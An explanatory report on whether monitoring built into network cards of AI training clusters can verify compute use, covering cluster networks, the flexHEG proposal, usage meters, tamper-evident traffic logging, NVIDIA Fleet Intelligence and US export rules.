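# Can monitoring built into the network hardware of AI training clusters be trusted?

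## How AI clusters are wired and who wants to monitor them

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that work together to train one model. The arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. The largest models do not fit into the memory of a single accelerator, so engineers divide each model, and the data it learns from, among thousands of them. The accelerators have to exchange results with each other throughout training. Much of that exchange passes through network cards, the devices that servers use to send data to each other.

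Governments may want to check what a company, or another state, did with such a cluster. One proposal is to build the checking into the network cards. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked it out in some detail for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, in *Part II* of a three-part report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG). Their card would watch the traffic, control who can take part in the exchange, and report on the work in a form that an outsider could believe. Judging the idea requires knowing where the card sits in a cluster and what bypasses it.

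### One piece of data on its way through the cluster

During training, each accelerator uses the examples it has just processed to calculate proposed changes to the model's parameters, called gradients. The accelerators have to pool their gradients before the next step can begin. Suppose one block of gradients is in the memory of an accelerator in a Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA lists as in full production. The rack holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), spread across removable trays.

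If the block has to reach another accelerator in the same rack, it travels over a link called NVLink and through one switch, without passing through a network card. These links and switches form the scale-up network. According to NVIDIA, every accelerator has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, and can reach any of the other 71 at the same speed. The switches can also do part of the addition as the data passes through.

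If the block has to go to another rack, a network card in the same tray reads it directly from the accelerator's memory. The card splits the data into packets, addresses them, encrypts them if the operator has turned encryption on, and paces their release so that thousands of cards sending at once do not overload the switches. The packets travel over the scale-out network to a card in the other rack, which writes the contents directly into the receiving accelerator's memory. This technique is called remote direct memory access (RDMA). Because no CPU at either end copies the data, a CPU-based monitor could miss this traffic entirely.

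Accelerators have much less bandwidth between racks than within them. NVIDIA gives each accelerator in the Vera Rubin rack 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second of scale-out bandwidth. If that figure is for one direction, as network speeds usually are, NVLink, which connects accelerators within the rack, is nine times as fast. In the older GB200 NVL72, it was eighteen times as fast. Large training runs still depend on the slower links between racks. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3, which trained on 16,000 accelerators; at 72 to a rack, that many would fill more than 220 racks.

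Two more networks serve the same machines. A front-end network brings in training data, carries saved copies of the model to storage and connects the cluster to its users and the internet. A slow management network lets staff supervise the hardware. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, a reference design for clusters of GB200 racks, keeps them all physically apart:

| Network | What it carries | Where a server connects to it |
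|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Traffic among the accelerators of one rack | NVLink ports on the accelerators |
| Scale-out (also back-end or compute network) | Traffic among accelerators in different racks | Four ConnectX-7 network cards per tray |
| Front-end (storage and in-band management) | Training data, saved models, user access, internet | Two BlueField-3 cards per tray |
| Out-of-band management | Monitoring and remote control of the hardware | A small management controller on the board |

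A tray in this design holds four accelerators, so each has one card for the scale-out network. The front-end network uses separate cards. A scheme that replaced only the ConnectX cards would not monitor the BlueField cards or any data leaving the cluster through them.

### Four kinds of network card

Network cards differ greatly in how much they do. The simplest are fixed-function cards, whose circuits move packets between a cable and the server's memory and leave every decision to the CPU. RDMA cards, such as the ConnectX series, also track connections, resend lost packets and enforce rules about which regions of memory a remote machine may read or write.

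A SmartNIC adds processors that its owner can program. High-end SmartNICs, called data processing units (DPUs), usually run their own full operating system. BlueField-4, the DPU in the Vera Rubin rack, combines a 64-core CPU with a ConnectX-9 networking chip in one package and has 128 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes the company's software for BlueField-4, which handles traffic measurement, threat detection, encryption and storage access on the card itself. Some cards carry a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can rearrange after manufacture, so the card's behaviour can be changed through its circuits as well as its code.

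These categories overlap. ConnectX-9 counts as an RDMA card, but NVIDIA advertises it as having programmable congestion control, encryption engines, and the ability to check its own start-up code and prove its identity to other machines. This helps anyone who wants a monitor on the card soon, because some of the necessary parts are already there. It also means that hardly any card in a current AI cluster is as simple as a fixed-function card.

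### What the verifier wants, and why nobody trusts the box

Every version of the proposal involves an operator, which runs the cluster and has to show what it did with it, and a verifier, which checks the operator's claims and may be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign state. A verifier could want the network cards to record which machines exchanged data and when, limit which machines may do so, and report how much computing a training run used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits and the reports. Encrypted links between the parts of a cluster could show which accelerators belong to it and, if the law allowed, cap their number. Verifiable reports would support rules like the one in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained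 with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A few computer security terms recur in all these designs. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's own processors; a network card has its own firmware, separate from the server's operating system. The trusted computing base is every part of a system that must work correctly for the system's security claims to hold, so a smaller one leaves less to check. A hash is a short value computed from any amount of data. In practice, nobody can find different data with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

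If a card signs the hash of a log, the operator can keep the log in-house but cannot swap in another one later. A device with secure boot starts only firmware that its maker has signed. In attestation, the device signs a statement of what it is and which firmware it has loaded. All of this depends on the secret key having stayed secret and the device doing what its design specifies.

The two parties differ on that assumption. The operator has the machines in its own building, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that hardware-security specialists generally expect an owner with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat both signed firmware and attestation. The device's maker may not be neutral either. Shavit raises the possibility that a chipmaker and an operator collude on firmware with a hidden way to switch off the logging, and Petrie and Aarne add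 that a state subject to a treaty may have helped design the equipment that monitors it.

The operator has just as much reason to refuse a device that the verifier supplies. The network cards carry everything that accelerators in different racks exchange, including parts of a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A hidden function in a card could copy that traffic or, during a political crisis, stop it. Petrie and Aarne therefore list the absence of backdoors for surveillance or control as a design goal, alongside resistance to cheating.

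Within one country, the operator and regulator may be able to avoid the problem by relying on a third party such as a cloud provider. Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have no third party whom all sides would let look that deeply into their AI programmes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same difficulty, that states may not restrain themselves if they cannot confirm that others do, and could lose their position if they restrained themselves alone. The device therefore has to convince two parties who suspect each other and may both suspect its manufacturer, which is much harder than keeping a company's equipment safe from outsiders.

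### From the accelerator to the network card

The idea that hardware could back up claims about AI is older than the interest in network cards. By 2020 researchers were recommending that accelerators have secure enclaves, which are protected areas where a program can run without interference from the rest of the machine. They also wanted a standard way to measure the computing power a project uses, so that an auditor could compare how much an organisation had with how much it reported using and ask about any difference.

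Shavit turned this into a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. He too placed the monitor on the accelerator, whose firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model held in its memory for inspectors to check later. The network comes up mainly as an unsolved problem. Shavit wanted to exempt some chips, for teaching or small research projects, and suggested that this might be safe if their connections made large-scale training impossible. He left outside the paper's scope how a verifier could confirm afterwards which chips had been connected to each other.

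The flexHEG design fills that gap and moves the monitor out of the accelerator's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne divide their system into a guarantee processor, an auditable processor that watches an accelerator and checks whether its work obeys agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware against tampering or at least reveals it. For stronger assurance, they add an "interlock", a component on the path by which data and instructions enter and leave the accelerator. The interlock handles the real data and can hold it back, whereas a sensor beside the path can only measure, and an operator may find ways to feed it false readings. The interlock can also treat the accelerator as a black box, so nobody needs to trust or even know its inner workings.

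An interlock could go on the accelerator chip, next to it, in its memory, or in a separate device on the network. The closer it is to the arithmetic, the more data it has to keep up with. Petrie and Aarne compare the rates for an H100, an accelerator from 2022, which moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from memory, 900 gigabytes over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Inspection is easiest at the network card because the least data passes through it, but it is also least complete there. In an NVL72, the card does not meet the strict definition of an interlock, since data can enter the accelerator by NVLink without passing through the card.

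Despite this, one reason to favor the network card is that it could be deployed sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that monitoring hardware built into accelerators would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. They wanted something ready by 2027. A part that technicians can fit to existing machines avoids most of that wait, and among such parts they call the network card the most promising for outside developers.

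Of the several reasons they give, the strongest is the card's position. It lies on the main route between accelerators in different racks and forms a natural border between a server and everything outside it. A server's management module would be easier to replace, but it lies off that route, so an operator could more easily feed it false data. Amazon already uses this border in its Nitro system, where cards keep different customers' virtual machines apart. Nitro is a limited precedent, because Amazon both designs the cards and runs the data centres, and its customers have to trust it on both counts.

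The card is also replaceable. Amazon puts its own cards into its NVL72 systems, so a rack does not depend on NVIDIA's, and a monitoring card could come from a maker that both sides had vetted. Getting it installed would be harder. Petrie and Aarne concede that the big cloud companies have their own protocols and custom hardware for managing and encrypting their networks, and that replacing these would be possible but costly. They also concede that adding a part that performance depends on requires close cooperation from the people who run the cluster. Baker and colleagues class flexHEG with devices that intercept traffic between chips, and judge that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the accelerator. They also warn that many verification technologies have yet to be built or seriously tested.

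The remaining reason is that a network card's architecture, Petrie and Aarne write, is typically simpler than a CPU's, which can leave an attacker fewer openings. This is fair for cards in general but less so for a card that contains a 64-core CPU, and their own requirements add to the complexity. The monitoring card should encrypt 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second as the data passes, read the accelerator's memory, store months of logs and handle public-key cryptography. It should also have enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell accelerator, the generation before Rubin. They estimate that designing an open-source processor block for all this would take 10 to 40 person-years. It is unclear whether a network card with all these functions would still be simple enough to keep its security advantage.

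## What a network card can see and what usage it can report

A network card on the scale-out network handles every packet that its accelerator exchanges with other racks. For each packet it can record the time, the size, the sender and the recipient. It can also read the contents if the accelerator passes it unencrypted data and the card does the encrypting. Traffic that stays on NVLink never reaches the card, and the card does none of the arithmetic. Any figure it reports for computing must therefore be inferred from traffic or taken from readings elsewhere in the machine.

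### How much of the work bypasses the card

The H100's route to the wider network can carry 128 gigabytes per second, according to Petrie and Aarne, which is about 14% of the bandwidth of NVLink and 4% of the bandwidth of the accelerator's own memory. Their example of a modern network card, the ConnectX-8, handles up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. A Vera Rubin rack gives each accelerator the equivalent of two such cards, only about a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth. Engineers also have good reason to keep the heaviest exchanges inside the rack, where the links are fastest, so the card's share of the actual traffic may be even smaller than its share of the bandwidth.

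An operator could train a model within one rack without sending anything between racks, but a large training run would take years. Suppose a rack has 72 accelerators, each capable of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that they achieve 40% of that speed in practice. The rack would perform 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and take about 4.4 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

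The speed assumed in the example is modest. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit integers, and newer accelerators are faster, especially when they calculate with shorter numbers. The time needed falls in proportion to the speed. If a Vera Rubin rack sustained ten times the rate in the example, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over five months and 10²⁶ in 4.4 years. A scale-up network that joined ten times as many accelerators would shorten the time by the same factor.

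Smaller jobs fit easily inside a single rack. The slower rack in the example could perform 10²³ operations in 16 days, and the faster one in less than two. Ignoring activity within a rack would matter little for a rule about the very largest training runs, but a verifier enforcing a rule about modifying existing models could miss the whole job. The operator would still have to bring data in and take the finished model out, but the verifier could detect these transfers only by also monitoring the front-end cards.

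The card may also be able to see inside the rack by using RDMA to read its accelerator's memory. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA supports this kind of access by other companies' devices. A monitor could copy parts of the memory at unannounced times. The copies would include results computed from data that reached the accelerator over NVLink without passing through the card. Petrie and Aarne suggest using these snapshots to check claims about a model's architecture and to give auditors a record of the accelerator's state.

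The card could only sample the accelerator's memory, though. Even if it used the entire 128-gigabyte route for inspection and left nothing for training, it would read memory at about 4% of the rate at which the accelerator uses it. Inspection also conflicts with NVIDIA's confidential computing, a feature that shields the accelerator's data from the rest of the machine. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, the feature blocked memory access by third-party devices, so NVIDIA would have to change it before an operator could use both the protection and the monitor. A capable operator might also be able to falsify the result, because the data may pass through several components on its way to the card.

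### Reconstructing a cluster from its cards

A verifier usually wants to know how large a training run was, but a single network card has little information about that. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, which is an obstacle to using networking equipment to limit cluster size. It affects reporting just as much.

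The card can also read the addresses on packets, which identify the distant machines it exchanges data with, but not the machines that those exchange data with in turn. The most familiar method of pooling gradients shows how much this matters. Suppose 16 racks each hold a complete copy of a model, called a replica, and each replica learns from different examples. The model has 70 billion parameters, with a 2-byte gradient for each, so every replica produces 140 gigabytes of gradients per step.

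In a ring all-reduce, the replicas form a circle, and each divides its 140 gigabytes of gradients into 16 pieces. Each replica sends a piece to the next replica, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After 15 such transfers, each replica holds one piece of the finished total. Another 15 transfers distribute the finished pieces to all the replicas. Each replica has then sent 2 × (15/16) × 140 = 262.5 gigabytes, or about 3.6 gigabytes for each of the 72 cards in its rack.

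Every card in this ring sends gradients to one partner and receives them from another. If the operator expanded the ring from 16 racks to 1,600, each card would still have two partners, and the amount each replica sends would rise only from 262.5 to 279.8 gigabytes. A verifier who saw only one card's record could hardly tell the two clusters apart.

The verifier therefore has to combine the records of all the cards to find groups of machines that exchanged data, directly or through other machines. This works only if the set of cards is complete. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an operator could split a training run between two supposedly separate clusters and use a few compromised devices to carry averaged gradients between them. Tampering with a handful of cards would be enough, because the averaged gradients already combine the work of an entire cluster. Data could also leave an accelerator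 through the server's CPU and travel on from there, though more slowly.

Cluster management software has the overview that a single network card lacks. NVIDIA's tools, for example, can already show an operator how a network is connected. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on such software without giving the operator easy ways to tamper with it. Large data centres also use different layouts, suppliers and tools. The choice is between software that covers the whole network but is controlled by the operator, and reports from many individual cards, which each cover less but might be harder to falsify.

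### Usage meters, and why bytes are a poor measure of computing

A usage meter counts some aspect of a device's activity and signs the result. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device generates a pair of cryptographic keys, ideally in a dedicated security module, and the verifier receives the public key before measurement begins. The device then takes its readings, such as the number of clock cycles, inside a protected area and signs them with the private key.

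A valid signature shows which device produced a reading, but not whether the reading measures the right thing. A meter on an accelerator can count clock cycles or operations, while a network card's own meter can count bytes, packets and hours of activity. The number of bytes may have very little to do with the number of operations.

The ring of 16 replicas is an example. The amount of traffic depends on the size of the model and the number of replicas, but not on how many examples the replicas processed before they pooled their gradients. The amount of computing does depend on it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. Doubling the batch, which is the number of tokens processed per step, doubles the computing and leaves the gradient traffic unchanged:

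| Tokens per step, all replicas | Gradients sent per replica | Operations per step | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 262.5 GB | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 million | 262.5 GB | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.9 seconds |
| 16 million | 262.5 GB | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | 5.8 seconds |

The times assume 1,152 accelerators (16 racks of 72) with the speed and utilisation of the slower rack above.

Gradients arrive in bursts, so a card that records the time of each burst can measure the length of a step, shown in the last column. If the verifier also knows the number of accelerators and their top speed, it can calculate the most operations they could have performed in that step. In the first row, 1,152 accelerators could perform at most 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, 2.5 times the true figure. The verifier could calculate much the same limit from a list of the chips and the elapsed time, without looking at any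 traffic, but the card adds evidence that these particular accelerators were working together.

Several ordinary engineering choices reduce the traffic without changing the amount of computing. If the switches add up the gradients, each replica sends its own only once, which takes 140 gigabytes instead of 262.5. Storing each gradient in 1 byte halves that, and training methods that communicate less often can reduce it much further. A verifier who converted bytes into operations at a fixed rate would therefore count fewer operations for an operator who made any of these choices.

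Some traffic does grow with the number of tokens. Engineers may split one replica across racks, with one rack running the early layers and another the later ones. The intermediate results for each token then cross the network. If a layer produces 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, that is about 16 kilobytes per token, and a similar amount comes back during the gradient calculation. Someone who knew this layout could estimate the number of tokens from the number of bytes sent. But an operator who keeps each replica inside a rack, as in the example, sends no such traffic through the cards.

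### Counting operations across accelerators

To close the gap, the verifier needs either the model's size and the number of tokens, or a count of operations from the accelerators themselves. Petrie and Aarne worked out a scheme for the second option. They were worried about two kinds of false accounting that a total of chip-hours would not expose. An operator could claim that 80% of a data centre was answering users' requests and 20% was training, when all of it was used for one training run. Or it could present successive parts of one long run as unrelated projects.

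Their scheme tracks data through interlocks, the components that everything entering or leaving an accelerator has to pass through. It assumes that each interlock has a count of the operations its accelerator has performed. That count could come from the accelerator's performance counters, from an analysis of the programs sent to it, or from its power use. The first two are only as reliable as the accelerator itself. Power use is harder to falsify without altering the hardware, but it gives only an approximate count.

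At the start, the operator switches every accelerator off and on to clear its memory, and each interlock starts a log with a new identifier and a count of zero. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches the whole log. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log and, for each source in both logs, keeps the higher count. The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data now on that accelerator.

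Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A already has its own 2,000 in the log and adds only B's 1,000, so it reports the correct 3,000.

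Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log with a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which they consider insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators usually send. For the ring of 1,152 accelerators, a log of around 35 kilobytes would be attached to each piece of about 120 megabytes. The overhead would be more significant in a much larger cluster, because a ring all-reduce sends many separate pieces and each one needs an up-to-date log. A 30-megabyte log would add a quarter to the size of every 120-megabyte piece. They suggest that intermediate machines could reduce this overhead by summarising the counts for whole groups.

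Data from outside needs separate treatment because an operator could train a model halfway, save it, and bring it back as if it were ordinary training data. The interlock would therefore record the amount and hash of outside data, and an auditor would later confirm that the data was what the operator claimed. Alternatively, the rules could impose a delay before outside data may enter. In one of Petrie and Aarne's examples, each run has to stop at 10²⁶ operations and a saved model has to wait three months before another run can use it, so reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to substantially slow clusters that try to combine their work in parallel.

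The scheme is hard to apply to a network card because no log would accompany data that arrives over NVLink, so the receiving accelerator's history would be incomplete. A cautious verifier could treat the rack as a single source and attach the combined count from all 72 accelerators to anything that leaves it. This would overstate the total whenever the rack was running several unrelated jobs, but it would not miss the work behind the data. It would also need a reliable count from every accelerator, which the cards cannot produce from network traffic alone.

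### Telling training from inference

Some rules depend on what the computing was for, so a verifier may want to distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Network traffic offers some evidence. In a typical large training run, thousands of cards send similar amounts of data at the same moments, step after step, for weeks. Inference traffic tends to follow user demand, and a model that fits inside one rack needs to exchange little data with other racks.

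O'Gara and colleagues list the number of accelerators, steady throughput near the maximum, and characteristic communication patterns as signs of large-scale training. People could write rules based on these signs or train a machine-learning classifier on records from real clusters. Petrie and Aarne add power use and patterns of memory use, and suggest that a language model running inside the data centre could review the records without sending any of them to the verifier.

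These are proposals, and the important question is how accurate they would be against someone trying to cheat. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that researchers still had to assemble a dataset of permitted and forbidden workloads, develop the classifiers, and have people try to fool them. If a data centre ran 10,000 permitted jobs and the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of them, investigators would have to clear 100 false alarms before they could be confident about any real violation. Each investigation might also require the operator to reveal the details that the monitor was supposed to protect.

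An operator can disguise training by adding irrelevant computation or dividing the job among several data centres. If it has a copy of the classifier, it can keep adjusting a forbidden job until the classifier labels it as permitted, although each adjustment may make the job slower. Keeping the classifier secret would help, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would work against a state, and some agreements would require the method to be open. They propose keeping old records and rechecking them with each improved classifier, so that an operator who escapes detection would still risk discovery later.

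Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, even when the operator is honest. The model generates many answers and then learns from the better ones. While it is generating answers, the traffic can look much like inference because the accelerators are doing inference. To recognize this as training, a classifier would have to connect the generation to the updates that follow, which may happen on different machines.

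### What NVIDIA's fleet software reports

The monitoring closest to deployment is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a service that collects readings from accelerators through a small program, or agent, that runs on each server rather than on the network card. NVIDIA introduced it in 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to monitor the health of their equipment, and stressed at the time that its accelerators contained no hardware tracking. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Customers are to use it to show American export officials which chips they have and where the chips are.

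The agent reads the condition of the server, its accelerators, NVLink and the network, and sends the results to NVIDIA's cloud. It cannot change the server's settings, and NVIDIA has published its source code. For the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators, the service also uses attestation. A separate NVIDIA service compares the accelerator's signed measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily, and customers can also run it on demand. The monitoring service supports Hopper accelerators, the generation that includes the H100, but does not offer attestation for them.

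The agent covers more than a network card could in one respect, because it collects readings on NVLink. But it runs on a server that the operator controls, and the attestation that NVIDIA describes concerns the accelerator's firmware and configuration, so it does not establish that every other reading is true. The agent also serves a different purpose. A verifier could learn from it that a chip is genuine, in the right country and busy, without learning whether it was used that month to train a model or to answer questions.

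NVIDIA gave neither a starting date for the requirement nor its method of checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). One possible method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly cannot be far away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s. NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators, about the number O'Gara and colleagues give for one leading developer's training effort.

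### What American law requires

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against the smuggling of AI chips, bears on this kind of monitoring. In early December 2026 it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of exported AI chips or keeping an inventory of them. Eastland notes that an industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

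The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 did not specify a particular mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition, which allows software, firmware, hardware or physical security, including periodic on-site inspections. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. A monitor on a network card might qualify, but so might an auditor checking serial numbers. Either would be used to check whether the chips had reached a forbidden country, not how much training they had done.

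The other measure, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has been in force since 19 November 2026. It restricts remote rental of American chips by companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company's headquarters, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre giving such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres that already provided that much access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

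The unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100's value is nearly 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to TechCrunch. If the accelerators in the earlier example reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 300 of them, or just over four racks, would be enough.

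Records from network cards could help apply this rule in at least two places. The threshold covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network, and the records could show whether two sites were doing so. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Applying that exemption raises the classification problem again, because it requires knowing what a customer's computing was for.

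For now, BIS relies on paperwork for both. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes obligations to obtain licences, check who owns a data centre's customers, and keep records of those checks. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must treat a customer's refusal to give enough information as a warning sign. Neither article describes a duty to install monitoring on network cards.

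The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had previously told companies that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The bill was still pending as of early December.

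## Logging traffic so that the record can be checked later

The American export rules depend on records that companies keep about themselves, and a company can rewrite its own records. A network card could make this much harder by hashing the traffic as it passes and sending the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data and, if the verifier later asks for part of it, has to produce exactly the bytes the card hashed.

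### From traffic to a signed record

Suppose a card runs at its full 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, cuts the data into 1-megabyte blocks and calculates a 32-byte hash of each. It produces 100,000 hashes per second. Both sides have to agree beforehand where each block ends, since the same data cut at different points gives completely different hashes.

The card then links the hashes so that nobody can remove or reorder them unnoticed. The simplest way is a chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry alters every later one. Checking a single block in a chain is slow, because the verifier may need all 100,000 hashes from that second, or 3.2 megabytes.

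A Merkle tree is quicker to check than a hash chain. The card hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. For 100,000 blocks this takes 17 rounds of pairing. To show that a block belongs to the tree, the operator supplies the block and 17 other hashes, which take up 544 bytes, and the verifier recalculates the root. A card can use both methods by building one tree per second and chaining the roots.

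Next, the card adds a serial number and the time to the root, signs the result and sends it to the verifier. The signature stops the operator from inventing a root on another computer. Sending it promptly limits the damage if the operator later steals the card's signing key, because the operator could then sign false roots but could not change the ones the verifier already holds.

Hashing does not fully hide data that the verifier can guess. A verifier who can see individual hashes could hash a public model in the same way and look for matches. The card can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each hash and giving that value to the operator to store with the data.

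The verifier picks blocks to check only after the card has fixed the log's contents, so the operator cannot prepare honest records for just those blocks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes this procedure for devices inside a data centre that copy the traffic between a group of servers and the front-end network, but it would also work for a network card. The operator takes the chosen data to an isolated checking facility in its own building, so the plaintext never leaves the building. The operator fails the check if it cannot produce a chosen block or if the block does not match its hash.

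### Dropped packets, wrong clocks and lost records

Networks sometimes lose packets, and the sender's card then sends them again, so it handles those packets twice while the receiver's card handles them only once. If both cards hash packets in the order they pass, their logs will differ even when the operator is honest and the cards are working correctly. The cards therefore have to number the data and recognise repeats. Petrie and Aarne give a similar warning about a related safeguard, in which a card occasionally signs a hash of its earlier hashes.

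A loss inside the logger is more serious. If hashing falls behind and the card misses one packet, its hash of the whole block will not match the hash of the operator's complete copy, and an honest operator will fail the check. If the card skips blocks whenever it is busy, a dishonest operator could flood it with small packets to hide other traffic. A card on the data path can avoid both problems by holding traffic back until the hashing is done, though this slows the traffic somewhat.

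A wrong clock distorts any estimate that depends on time. If the clock runs 10% slow, a 30-day training run appears to take 27 days. An operator who could set the clock back could also present a newly invented log as a month old. The verifier can limit this by recording when each root arrives, which gives the latest possible date for the data. It can also regularly send the card a fresh random number to include in the next root, which gives the earliest possible date for that root.

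Cankaya would leave time stamps out of the device's messages because a malicious device could hide stolen data in their last digits. If the device reports nanoseconds but nobody can check a time stamp to better than a microsecond, the last three digits can carry about 10 bits. A device that time-stamps each of 100,000 hashes per second could leak nearly 11 gigabytes a day this way, compared with about 108 kilobytes if it sends one time stamp per second. In Cankaya's design, the operator and the verifier each record when the hashes arrive instead.

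If a root doesn't arrive, the verifier can detect the gap from the serial numbers and the chain. Cankaya suggests signing the roots of "Merkle mountain ranges", a form of Merkle tree that grows as new entries arrive. Each new root then also covers all the earlier ones.

Losing the data itself is harder to handle fairly, because honest operators' disks fail too. If the parties agreed to tolerate a loss of 0.1%, an operator could deliberately lose 8.64 terabytes a day from a card running at full rate, enough for 61 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. A flipped bit in memory can also make an honestly recorded block fail its check. Cankaya worries that a cheat could pass off a violation as such a fault, and that an agreement would collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating. He wants the parties to measure typical false alarms in advance and agree on how an investigation would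 proceed.

### Storing the log and the data

A log can be far smaller than the traffic it covers. The table shows the storage needed for one card at full rate, excluding signatures.

| What someone has to store | Per second | Per day | Over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data itself | 100 GB | 8.64 PB | 778 PB |
| One 32-byte hash per 4,096-byte packet | 781 MB | 67.5 TB | 6.1 PB |
| One 32-byte hash per megabyte | 3.2 MB | 276 GB | 24.9 TB |
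| One 32-byte root per second | 32 bytes | 2.8 MB | 249 MB |

The card can keep only the root hashes, because the operator can recalculate the lower ones from the data. A reader made this point in a comment on *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design's account of its attempt to hash traffic at high speed.

The main burden is the volume of data, even when the cards run well below full rate. In the earlier example of 16 racks training a model with 70 billion parameters, each card sends about 3.6 gigabytes in a 1.5-second step. That comes to roughly 216 terabytes a day per card, or 249 petabytes a day for all 1,152 cards. Keeping 90 days of traffic would take more than 22 exabytes of storage.

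The operator may therefore prefer to delete the data and recompute it if the verifier asks, which Cankaya's design allows. But the hashes will match only if every bit of the recomputed data is the same. Shavit points out that small variations in the hardware make repeated training runs diverge. Ordinary networking software also doesn't always divide the same data into packets in the same way. Cankaya cites forthcoming research that solves the packet problem with specially written software, but the operator would still have to make the training itself exactly repeatable.

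The verifier could instead choose its blocks every hour. The operator could then delete the rest and would need to hold only about 10 petabytes at a time, but the verifier could no longer go back to old traffic with better methods.

### How many blocks to check

If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability that all *k* are genuine is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The probability of catching at least one false record is therefore:

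1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of records are false, 299 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The total number of records hardly matters. With 1-megabyte blocks, the verifier examines 299 megabytes whether the log covers a day or a year. For smaller fractions, the verifier needs about 3 divided by the fraction of records that are false: 2,995 checks for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%.

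The calculation holds only if the verifier picks every record with equal probability, the operator cannot predict the choice, and checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If a check reveals this only half the time, the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299. Sampling also cannot find traffic that bypassed the card, because that traffic is not in the log.

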